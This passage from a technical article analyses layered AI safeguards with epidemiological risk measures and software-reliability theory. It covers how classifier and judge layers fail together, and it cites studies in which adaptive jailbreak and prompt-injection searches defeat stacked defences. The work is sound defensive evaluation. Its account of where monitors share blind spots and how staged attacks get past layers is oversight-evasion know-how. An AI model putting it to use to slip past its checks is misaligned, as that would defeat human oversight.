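The added f cancels when we subtract one measured rate from another, leaving the true difference multiplied by 1 − f, but it doesn't cancel when we divide them. Suppose a layer lowers the true attack success rate from 10% to 1% and f is 5%. The measured rates are then 14.5% and 5.95%. The absolute reduction is 8.55 percentage points instead of 9, but the relative risk is 0.41 instead of 0.10, so the layer seems to stop about 59% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, when it actually stops 90%.

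The same error can create an interaction on the log scale. If the four true rates are 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the relative risks multiply exactly. With f at 5%, the measured rates are 81%, 43%, 24% and 14.5%, and the log measure rises from 1 to 1.14. By contrast, an interaction of zero on the probability scale would stay at zero as long as the judge makes errors at the same rate in all four cells. The error rates may differ if one layer produces evasive answers that are hard to grade.

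The argument about hidden traits matters less for safeguards. A tester can run the same attacks with a layer on and off, so the attackers' characteristics cannot explain a difference in results. Those characteristics could explain a difference between usage logs from customers who had a classifier and logs from customers who didn't, because the two groups might attract different attackers.

Researchers still confused absolute differences with ratios after the debate over whether smoking causes cancer had ended. Several studies reported that smoking raised women's relative risk of cancer more than men's, and researchers speculated that sex hormones interact with tobacco. Perneger, in *Sex, Smoking, and Cancer*, attributes this interpretation partly to a misunderstanding of relative and absolute risk. Suppose the baseline is 10 cases per 100,000 women and 20 per 100,000 men, and smoking adds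 100 cases per 100,000 in each sex. The relative risk is then 11 for women and 6 for men, although the absolute increase is the same.

### Where to use a limited resource

The case for absolute differences is clearest when someone has to decide where to intervene. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so it gives no reason to choose between them. But the 100 doses would cure three extra people if given to the first group and six if given to the second.

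The ratio can even be higher in the group where the drug cures fewer extra people. If the drug raises the second group's cure rate to 9% instead of 10%, the ratio there is 2.25, lower than in the first group, but 100 doses still cure five extra people, compared with three in the first group.

Their data on asbestos and smoking show the same conflict. Lung cancer risk among smokers was 4.5% with asbestos exposure and 0.95% without it. Among non-smokers, the risks were 0.67% and 0.11%. The risk ratio is larger for non-smokers (6.1) than for smokers (4.7). But if the risk differences are causal, removing asbestos from smokers' homes would prevent about six times as many cancers per person protected as removing it from non-smokers' homes.

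A constant ratio can also give false reassurance. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of venous thrombosis by a similar amount in women with and without the factor V Leiden mutation. But women with the mutation have about seven times the baseline risk, so oral contraceptives cause many more extra cases per thousand women in that group. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a doctor who looks only at the ratio might conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing oral contraceptives.

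Now suppose a developer can add a classifier to one of two products. The figures are invented.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without the classifier | 40% | 4% |
| Attack success rate with the classifier | 20% | 1% |
| Relative risk | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Odds ratio | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Absolute risk reduction | 20 points | 3 points |

The classifier has a larger effect on product B by both ratios. But if the products face equal numbers of equally harmful attacks, the classifier is better used on product A, where it prevents 200 successes in every 1,000 attempts, compared with 30 on product B.

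The same reasoning applies to a second layer. Suppose two copies of a product have the rates from the earlier worked example, 80%, 40%, 20% and 6%, and only one copy has the first layer. Adding the second layer lowers the unprotected copy's rate from 80% to 20%, a fall of 60 points, and the protected copy's rate from 40% to 6%, a fall of 34 points. The relative reduction is larger for the protected copy, with a relative risk of 0.15 against 0.25, but the layer stops more attacks on the unprotected one. The 26-point difference between the two falls is the interaction on the probability scale, so this measure shows where the second layer would stop more attacks.

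### Number of attempts and severity of harm

Products rarely face equal numbers of attacks or equal harm from each success. If a product faces n attempts and each success does harm s on average, the harm that a layer prevents is

n × s × (rate without the layer − rate with it).

Suppose product A faces 1,000 attempts a month and product B faces 20,000. The classifier would prevent 200 successes on A and 600 on B, so the choice changes to B. It changes back to A if the average success on A does more than three times as much harm as one on B, perhaps because A can access customers' accounts and B only answers questions.

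The formula suits harm that accumulates with each success, as with phishing messages. It is less suitable if one success gives an attacker everything they need, as a working exploit might, because later successes then add little harm and stopping only some attempts may not prevent any of it.

A classifier also differs from a dose of medicine because it has to screen harmless requests to find the attacks. Suppose A handles 1 million requests a month and B handles 100 million. Screening a million requests would prevent 200 successful attacks on A but only 6 on B, which matters if the developer can screen only a fixed number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, screening every request would block about 1,000 harmless requests a month on A and 100,000 on B, or about 5 for each attack prevented on A and 167 on B.

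None of these calculations can use a ratio without also knowing the baseline.

### Red-team baselines

The allocation argument takes the baselines as given. In medicine this is often reasonable, because patients have some risk of disease whether or not anyone studies them. In a red-team test, the testers prefer attacks that work, which raises the baseline and therefore the absolute reduction that any good layer achieves.

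Suppose a layer lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% on a red-team collection. In deployment, only 5% of harmful attempts resemble that collection, and the rest would fail even without the layer. The layer then lowers the success rate in deployment from 4% to 2%. The absolute reduction is 40 percentage points on the collection and 2 in deployment, and the odds ratio changes from 0.17 to 0.49, but the relative risk is 0.50 in both settings.

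This is a serious problem for anyone who compares absolute reductions from different tests. In the two-product example, A's baseline of 40% might mean that A is easier to attack, or only that its testers had better prompts. In the second case, someone who subtracts the rates could put the classifier on the wrong product. The formula for harm prevented is still correct, but it has to be used with the success rates of the attempts each product will face in use.

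In this example, the relative risk carries over from the test only because the attacks that can succeed are of the same kind in both settings. It may not carry over if the mix of those attacks changes. For example, the likelihood filter in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* stops suffix attacks but not fluent ones. The table shows how the filter would perform against three mixes of the two, given that 32% of suffix attacks and 74% of fluent attacks succeed without safeguards.

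| Share of suffix attacks | Without the filter | With the filter | Absolute reduction | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34.1% | 3.7% | 30.4 points | 0.11 |
| 50% | 53% | 37% | 16 points | 0.70 |
| 5% | 71.9% | 70.3% | 1.6 points | 0.98 |

A tester who used equal numbers of both attacks would report a reduction of 16 points and a relative risk of 0.70. Neither result would predict the filter's effect on either of the other mixtures.

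### Whether relative risks or odds ratios carry over better

A risk difference measured at one baseline transfers poorly to another, because a layer cannot lower a 2% success rate by 40 points. VanderWeele and Knol cite several reviews of meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many trials) that found ratios more consistent than differences. In one set of 125 meta-analyses, results varied significantly between trials in 47% of them when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. In another set of 78, the shares were 35% for risk differences, 29% for odds ratios and 27% for relative risks. These reviews give little reason to choose one ratio over the other. VanderWeele and Knol also caution that tests on the ratio scales may have less statistical power to detect variation.

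In a 2022 debate in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Suhail Doi and colleagues called for odds ratios to replace relative risks, because the baseline risk limits how large a relative risk can be. If the baseline is 50%, for example, the relative risk cannot exceed 2, so a change in the ratio may reflect the baseline instead of the treatment. Mengli Xiao and colleagues replied that odds ratios also vary with the baseline in published meta-analyses, and that analysts should model this variation instead of assuming that either ratio is constant.

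The objection about limits matters little for a layer that lowers attack success, because its relative risk can be anything from 0 to 1 at any baseline. It matters more for false refusals. The priming prompt in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* multiplied these by about 4.9, which would be impossible at any baseline above about 20%. Sheps's rule avoids this problem by comparing answered prompts instead.

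For attacks, the choice between the two ratios matters most when the baseline success rate is high in testing and low in deployment. Suppose a layer lowers the rate from 80% to 40% in a red-team test, and the baseline in deployment is 2%.

| Measure carried over | Value in the test | Predicted success rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 40 points | −38% |
| Relative risk | 0.50 | 1.0% |
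| Odds ratio | 1/6 | 0.34% |

For every million attempts, the relative risk predicts 10,000 successes and the odds ratio about 3,400, so the relative risk gives the more cautious forecast here. The odds ratio is more cautious when a result from a low baseline is applied to a high one. If a layer halves a success rate of 2%, the relative risk predicts that the same layer would reduce an 80% rate to 40%, while the odds ratio predicts a fall only to 66%.

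Which forecast is better depends on why the baselines differ. If the deployment baseline is low because most attempts would fail anyway, and the rest are like the test attacks, the relative risk gives the correct forecast. If it is low because the deployed model is more resistant to every attack, and the layer raises a shared threshold as described earlier, the odds ratio may give the correct forecast. If the attacks in deployment are of different kinds, both forecasts may be wrong, as they were for the priming prompt. A developer can't tell which case applies from a general argument about ratios, and has to find out what the attempts in deployment look like.

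### Which scale serves which purpose

Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, state that neither the data nor the fit of a model can determine the right scale for an interaction. They advise researchers to match the scale to the aim of the study. They favor the additive scale for judging how an intervention would affect public health, whatever process causes the disease. For studying that process, they would choose a scale that fits current beliefs about it, though they admit the evidence is often unclear.

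The absolute scale is the right one for decisions that depend on a safeguard's consequences, such as which product should get a layer and whether the number of successful attacks the layer will prevent justifies the false refusals it will cause. The interaction on that scale is how much less a second layer reduces the attack success rate, in percentage points, because the first is already there.

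The relative risk is better for describing what a filter does to a given type of attack and for applying the result in settings where that type is more common or rarer. The interaction on the log scale shows whether a second layer stops the same share of otherwise successful attacks with and without the first. The odds ratio is mainly useful for layers that seem to raise a shared threshold, and for regression models whose results the analyst then converts into probabilities.

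The choice of scale does not affect how two layers for the same product rank against each other. Both layers start from the same baseline, so the one with the lower attack success rate has the larger absolute reduction, the smaller relative risk and the smaller odds ratio. The ranking could still change in deployment if the attacks there differ from those in the test.

A forecast for deployment needs both kinds of measure. Suppose a product faces 20,000 harmful attempts a month and the developer estimates that 2% of them, or 400, would succeed without the layer from the last table. The layer would prevent 200 of these successes if the relative risk of 0.50 applies, and about 330 if the odds ratio of 1/6 applies. If the true baseline is 0.2%, the two estimates fall to 20 and about 33. In this example, the error in the baseline changes the estimate more than the choice between the ratios does.

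## Why layers miss the same cases

A second layer is useful only if it stops cases that the first one misses. Layers can miss the same cases without sharing any code or data, because some cases are harder to recognise than others. This can happen even when separate teams built the layers or the layers run on different companies' models, although developers often expect such layers to catch each other's misses.

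### The joint miss rate of two layers

In a test where every case is harmful and would get through if no layer stopped it, p00 is 100%. The rates p10 and p01 are then the two layers' own miss rates, p1 and p2. The multiplicative rule predicts that both layers will miss a fraction p1 × p2 of the cases.

Let M1 equal 1 when the first layer misses a case and 0 when it stops the case, and define M2 the same way for the second layer. Their averages over all cases are the miss rates p1 and p2. The product M1 × M2 equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the joint miss rate is p1p2 plus the covariance of M1 and M2.

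The size of a covariance depends on how often the layers miss, which makes it hard to compare between pairs. Dividing it by the standard deviations of M1 and M2 gives their correlation, phi. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers missed independently, and the second is the excess over that rate. The table shows joint miss rates for two layers that miss equally often.

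| Each layer misses | phi = 0 | phi = 0.1 | phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.040% |

When phi is 0.4, the rate at which both layers miss a case is about 5 times the product of their individual miss rates if each layer misses 10% of cases, and about 400 times the product if each misses 0.1%. When both layers have the same miss rate p, the second layer misses a share p + phi(1 − p) of the cases the first one missed. This share approaches phi as p falls, so if phi is 0.4, the second layer never stops more than 60% of what the first one misses, however accurate both layers are.

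Correlation makes a second layer less useful, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that the layer still lowers the joint rate if it blocks anything the first one lets through. The paper also notes that the identity applies to two layers that judge the same input, so a correlation measured on the original prompts may not hold if one layer rewrites them.

### Limits on phi

A correlation can in principle range from −1 to 1, but phi usually can't. If p1 is the smaller miss rate, the joint rate is at most p1, and putting this into the identity gives

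maximum phi = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))).

The maximum phi equals 1 only when the miss rates are equal. If a strong layer misses 1% of cases and a weak one misses 50%, the maximum is 0.10. At that value, the weak layer misses everything that the strong one misses and adds nothing, but a tester who measured 0.10 might conclude that the layers are nearly independent.

Phi also has a lower limit, because the joint rate can't fall below zero. For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, that limit is about −0.11. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) gives a range of about −0.33 to 0.76 for events with probabilities of 30% and 20%.

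*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows that phi can reach both −1 and 1 only when each event has a probability of 50%, and concludes that it is not a particularly useful measure of dependence. Phi is still convenient for safeguards because it converts directly into a joint miss rate, but comparisons between pairs of safeguards with different miss rates should also report phi divided by its maximum possible value for each pair.

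### Difficulty alone produces correlated misses

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote on the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing the versions independently does not make them fail independently.

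Their model gives each input a difficulty d, the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on that input. Two versions chosen independently both fail on the input with probability d². Averaging over inputs gives the joint failure rate, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure rate = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. A variance is never negative, so the joint rate is at least as high as that prediction. The two are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

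Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra 0.01 comes only from the condition they share.

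The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. Two safeguards each miss 2% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

| | Share of cases | Each layer misses | Both miss | Contribution to the joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04 points |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 36% | 3.6 points |
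| All | 100% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 3.6 points |

Multiplying 7.8% by itself gives a predicted joint rate of 0.6%, a sixth of the true rate. The difference is the variance of difficulty, 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.02)², or about 3.0 percentage points. In the identity, phi is 0.42.

The second layer does badly because the first has already removed most of the easy cases. Hard cases are 10% of the original set but 77% of those that get past the first layer. The second layer misses 47% of the cases it receives, although it would miss 7.8% of the full set. A third layer of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to 2.2%, while multiplying the three layers' miss rates gives 0.05%.

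Phi also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If only 2% of the cases were hard, the same two layers would have a phi of 0.22. A phi measured on one collection of attacks may therefore not apply to another, even if the layers and their performance on each kind of case stay the same.

Different cases may be hard for layers that work differently. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two layers' difficulties, which can be zero or negative. If a different 10% of cases were hard for the second layer in the example, and the first layer's hard cases were easy for it, the joint miss rate would be 0.27%, less than half of what multiplication gives. Developing the layers independently isn't enough to achieve this, because two teams using the same method will tend to build layers with the same hard cases.

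Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all pairs of versions that developers might have produced. A particular pair can do better, and if two versions never fail on the same input, their failures are negatively correlated. Eckhardt and Lee's calculations also concern majority votes, whereas a safeguard stack usually fails only if every layer misses. The penalty in a voting system can still be large. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen versions.

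### Evidence from software and hardware

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on every version and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

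Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed. That is about ten times the roughly 126 tests that the reported test statistic implies if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed. Versions from different universities also failed together, so shared classes can't explain all of the overlap.

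Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. They also suggest that compilers and testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving the common ones. They caution that the result may not extend to other programs and does not prove that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

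Engineers who design safety equipment usually allow for shared failures with a number called the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain it as the share of one component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the redundant components, such as a design error or a calibration mistake. For two identical components that each fail with probability p on a given occasion, a simple version of the model gives

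joint failure rate ≈ beta × p + ((1 − beta) × p)².

With p at 1% and beta at 5%, shared causes contribute 0.05% and independent failures contribute 0.009%. When failures are rare, the shared-cause term is much larger than the independent term, and beta nearly equals phi.

The international standard IEC 61508 uses beta factors of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the final action. These values come from a 37-question checklist, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The values apply to hardware with deliberate protections against shared failures, so there is no reason to assume them for language models.

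### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation for five safeguards on AI agents, which can run commands and use other software. Each safeguard was a gate that checked an agent's proposed actions before they took effect. One was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models (GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models) prompted to judge the action.

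The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked, from three collections. The actions were written in advance and not adapted to the gates. Each gate could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a human for review. Yang's primary definition counts an action sent for review as caught, and the strict definition counts it as missed. The table uses the primary definition for two of the pairs.

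| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted by multiplication | Measured | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

Each of the two judges missed 59 actions. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about six, but they shared 29. A beta factor of about 46% would reproduce this overlap, which is far above the values in the hardware standard. The correlation between their misses (phi) was 0.43, close to the 0.42 in the worked example, where difficulty alone caused the overlap.

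The other pairs showed the same division. Under the strict definition, the median phi was 0.43 for the six pairs of judges and 0.01 for the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. All six correlations between judges were statistically significant, and none of the four involving the rules was.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and tested it on two of the three collections. Its misses correlated with those of all four original judges about as strongly as the Claude judges' misses correlated with each other.

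### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured rate if each missed as often as the layers in the stack typically do. The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of p1 × p2. If their misses are independent, the joint rate is g², so n is 2.

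For the two judges in the table, g is 10.5% and the joint rate is 5.2%. The formula gives ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and one judge, it gives about 2.1 layers. The result can exceed 2 because a slightly negative correlation brings the joint rate below the product of the two individual rates.

A pair of layers with completely overlapping misses doesn't always get a value of 1. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller miss rate, so n has a floor of

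ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1 if the layers miss equally often and rises as their miss rates move apart. The earlier pair that missed 1% and 50% of cases has a floor of 1.74, so a reading of 1.74 would mean the weak layer adds nothing. In a real case that Yang reports, a simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions, and its pairs with judges had readings of 1.91 to 1.97. The floors for these pairs were already 1.83 to 1.88, so the readings were bound to look close to independence.

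To allow for this, Yang also calculates how far each reading lies between the floor and 2. The table gives results under the strict definition.

| | Two judges | Rules and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Floor | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Position between the floor (0) and independence (1) | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.86 to 1.10 |

All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers.

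The number of equivalent layers depends on the gates' miss rates as well as their correlation. If phi stays at 0.4 while both miss rates fall from 10% to 0.1%, the number falls from 1.34 to 1.13. More accurate judges with the same correlation would therefore be equivalent to fewer layers, even though they would let fewer actions through.

### What an extra layer added

Under the strict definition, the three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge left 19 missed, while adding the rules instead left 4. The rules helped more even though they had a higher miss rate by themselves, 13.9% compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

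Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang tested an additional pack of rules that lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. When combined with any three of the four judges, the enlarged rule layer stopped the same actions the judges had missed as the original rule layer did. Nearly all of the actions the new rules caught were ones that all four judges already caught.

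In terms of the difficulty model, the new rules removed misses on cases that were easy for the judges. A larger share of the remaining misses fell on cases the judges also missed, so the correlation rose. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off for redundant programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

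Overlap between layers is an advantage for false alarms, as it is for false refusals. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and six of those actions were flagged by both. Together they therefore blocked 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if the false alarms had been independent. Yang considers six shared cases too few to draw conclusions from.

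### How far the results can be trusted

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. Failing to detect a correlation is weaker evidence of independence than showing that any correlation must be small. Yang tested for the latter by checking whether the odds ratio between the two layers' misses lay between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no association, but none of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a very strong positive one.

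A second test required phi to be within 0.30 of zero. All four pairs passed, but Yang rejected the test as too weak because a pair of judges with clearly correlated misses also passed.

Combining the three collections may also make the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. In the combined data, the odds ratios between the rules and the four judges ranged from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared cases only within the same collection, all four rose, to between 1.74 and 3.96. None was statistically significant, but all were above 1, which suggests shared misses. Combining the data can lower the odds ratios if the rules do worst on a collection where the judges do comparatively well, because the difference between collections then hides a positive correlation within them.

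The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions in a held-out collection from a domain they had not been written for, compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. Yang's project had tuned the rules on one of those two and patched them after finding gaps with the other. A reading near 2 doesn't mean that a stack is safe, because even a perfectly independent layer that misses 52.9% of cases lets through about half of what its partner misses.

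Results on another team's test set were less favourable to the rules. Every layer missed most of the 558 cases, and pairs of rules and a judge were only 0.43 to 0.49 of the way from the floor to independence. They were still closer to independence than pairs of judges, which were at 0.11 to 0.19, but by a smaller margin.

The two kinds of pair still differed after the models changed. When Yang repeated the measurements with fixed model versions, one judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the primary definition, mostly because an older version of the model replaced a newer one. Under the strict definition, pairs of judges were still equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs combining rules with a judge to 1.88 to 2.18. The correlations seem more stable than the miss rates, at least on these actions.

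### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from difficult cases. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it. Yang then compared the number of actions both judges missed with the number expected if their misses were independent among actions of similar difficulty.

The share of excess joint misses that difficulty accounted for depended on which other layers supplied the difficulty score. With the remaining two judges, the share was 53.9% under the primary definition and 61.8% under the strict one. Adding the rules to the score lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, because the rules' misses are a weak indicator of which actions are hard for judges.

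Dividing the overlap this way can't separate difficulty from a blind spot shared by all four judges. If they have one, the actions in it will receive high difficulty scores, and the calculation will attribute those shared misses to difficulty. The score is also coarse because it comes from only two other judges, so some real differences in difficulty will remain in the unexplained part. Yang concludes that the data can't identify the true share and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

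Under either explanation, another judge of the same kind should add little, so the distinction matters less to a developer choosing layers than to someone trying to fix the judges. Retraining might remove a shared blind spot, but it may not help when an action's text gives too little information to judge it.

### Counting escalation to a human

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, while each of the other gates sent between 2 and 17. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how these actions were treated.

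| Measurement | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons significantly favouring rules and a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions stopped by GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

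GPT-5.5 looked like the most accurate judge and the one least correlated with the others when escalation counted as a catch, but it was ordinary on both measures under the strict definition.

Which definition is correct depends on what happens to the escalated actions. The strict definition is right if they go ahead without human review, and the primary definition is right if a reviewer stops all of them. Most reviewers would stop some but not all. A reviewer who wrongly approved a fifth of the 47 actions would let about nine through. Adding the eight that GPT-5.5 missed outright gives a miss rate of 3.1%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, who might also make more mistakes on the actions that are hard for the models.

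## What changes when the layers are assembled and attacked as one system

Yang's experiment used the same harmful actions whichever gates were in place. The miss rates are therefore averages over a fixed set. They apply to an attacker who picks from that set at random, but real attackers look for whatever gets past every layer.

### Why an average over fixed attacks is not enough

As the previous section showed, two filters that each miss 10% of prompts together miss 1% if their misses are independent and 4.6% if phi is 0.4. That difference matters a great deal if prompts arrive at random, but much less if an attacker is searching for a prompt that works, because the attacker needs only one. The joint miss rate measures how common such prompts are in the test set, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to find.

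*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares fixed and adapted attacks on AI agents that use websites. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against one defence, SnapGuard, from 15.9% to 80.6%, but against another, DeAction, only from 70.4% to 74.1% on the same agent. The largest increases came where fixed attacks had worked least well, so tests with fixed attacks were least reliable for the defences that looked strongest.

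Other tests show the same pattern. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on a fixed benchmark had attack success rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences, many of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

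Stacks can have this weakness too. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI found that conventional attacks had a 0% success rate against a layered defence, but an attack that targeted the layers in stages had a 71% success rate.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that a tester might call "failing together". They use "behaviour" to mean a harmful result that an attacker wants, not the prompt used to get it.

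| Quantity | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | The behaviour, with a new prompt for each layer | Can an attacker get the same harmful result past each layer separately? |
| Shared failure on one input | The exact prompt | Does one prompt get past both layers? |
| Success against the assembled stack | Only the stack itself | How often does an attacker who targets the whole stack succeed? |

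Two layers can both be vulnerable on every behaviour even if each stops every prompt that gets past the other. Layers that fail on exactly the same prompts can also appear to share no vulnerable behaviours in test results. For example, a search might beat one layer on behaviours 1 to 50 and the other on behaviours 51 to 100, even though every prompt it found would get past both.

Neither quantity determines success against the assembled stack. An attacker facing both layers might find a prompt that neither separate search was designed to find, or there may be no prompt that gets past both. Layers that rewrite the prompt or change the model's instructions also change the input to the rest of the stack. The phi identity from the previous section covers only shared failure on one input.

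### The experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven layers: two surface filters, a guard model, two probes at different depths of the main model, a priming prompt and a perturbation aggregator. They attacked each layer separately and then the assembled stack, using an automated search that was given the identity of the defence. The search targeted 100 harmful behaviours and ran three times with different random seeds, for 300 attempts per layer.

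The main target was Vicuna-7B, and a second set of tests used Llama-2-7b-chat. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Vicuna's weak safety training was useful here, because researchers can study which failures a layer shares with other layers only if that layer sometimes fails.

Only the guard model and the aggregator detectably lowered the main search's success rate on Vicuna, from 74% to 3% and 65%, respectively. The guard model's result depended heavily on the search. A second search, which worked differently and had about a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded 67 times in 300 with no safeguard and 58 times with the guard model. The guard model's relative risk was therefore about 0.87 for that search, compared with 0.04 for the main one.

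### The no-safeguard control

Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated phi for each pair of layers from the behaviours on which each layer had failed. The 15 pairs without the guard model had values from 0.49 to 0.65, which on their own would suggest that the layers in each pair often fail on the same behaviours.

The control was phi between repeated runs of the same search against the model with no safeguard. The three values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Since no layers were present, the correlation could come only from the behaviours, the model, the search and the grading.

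Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, which is much less than the control values' range of 0.094. No pair of safeguards was therefore detectably more correlated than two attacks on an unprotected model, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the overlap to the particular layers in a pair. This doesn't make the layers independent, because 0.620 is itself a strong correlation.

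Grading errors don't seem to explain the result. When a human annotator's labels replaced the automatic ones for several hundred responses, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

Pairs that included the guard model had phi values of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values can be misleading because phi's maximum is lower when two success rates are far apart. With success rates of 3% and 72%, the maximum is about 0.11, which the guard and the likelihood filter reached. As far as these figures can show, the few behaviours that got past the guard also got past the filter.

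### How much difficulty explains

Some harmful behaviours are easier to obtain than others, whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated this effect with a random-intercept logistic model:

logit P = a + u,

where P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, a depends on the layer, and u depends on the behaviour. The model treats the values of u as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. Once a and u are known, it assumes that layers fail independently. Any correlation it predicts between layers therefore comes from difficulty alone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of redundant software.

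On Vicuna, u had a standard deviation of 2.73. A behaviour one standard deviation easier than average had about 15 times the odds of success, since e^2.73 is about 15. The remaining variation on the logistic scale has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, so behaviours accounted for

2.73² / (2.73² + 3.29) = 69%

of the total.

For the 15 pairs without the guard, the average phi was 0.585. The fitted model predicted 0.487 from difficulty alone, or 83% of that average. A second method adjusted each correlation for how often the behaviour succeeded with no safeguard. This reduced the average to 0.171, so by this method difficulty explained 71% of the original average.

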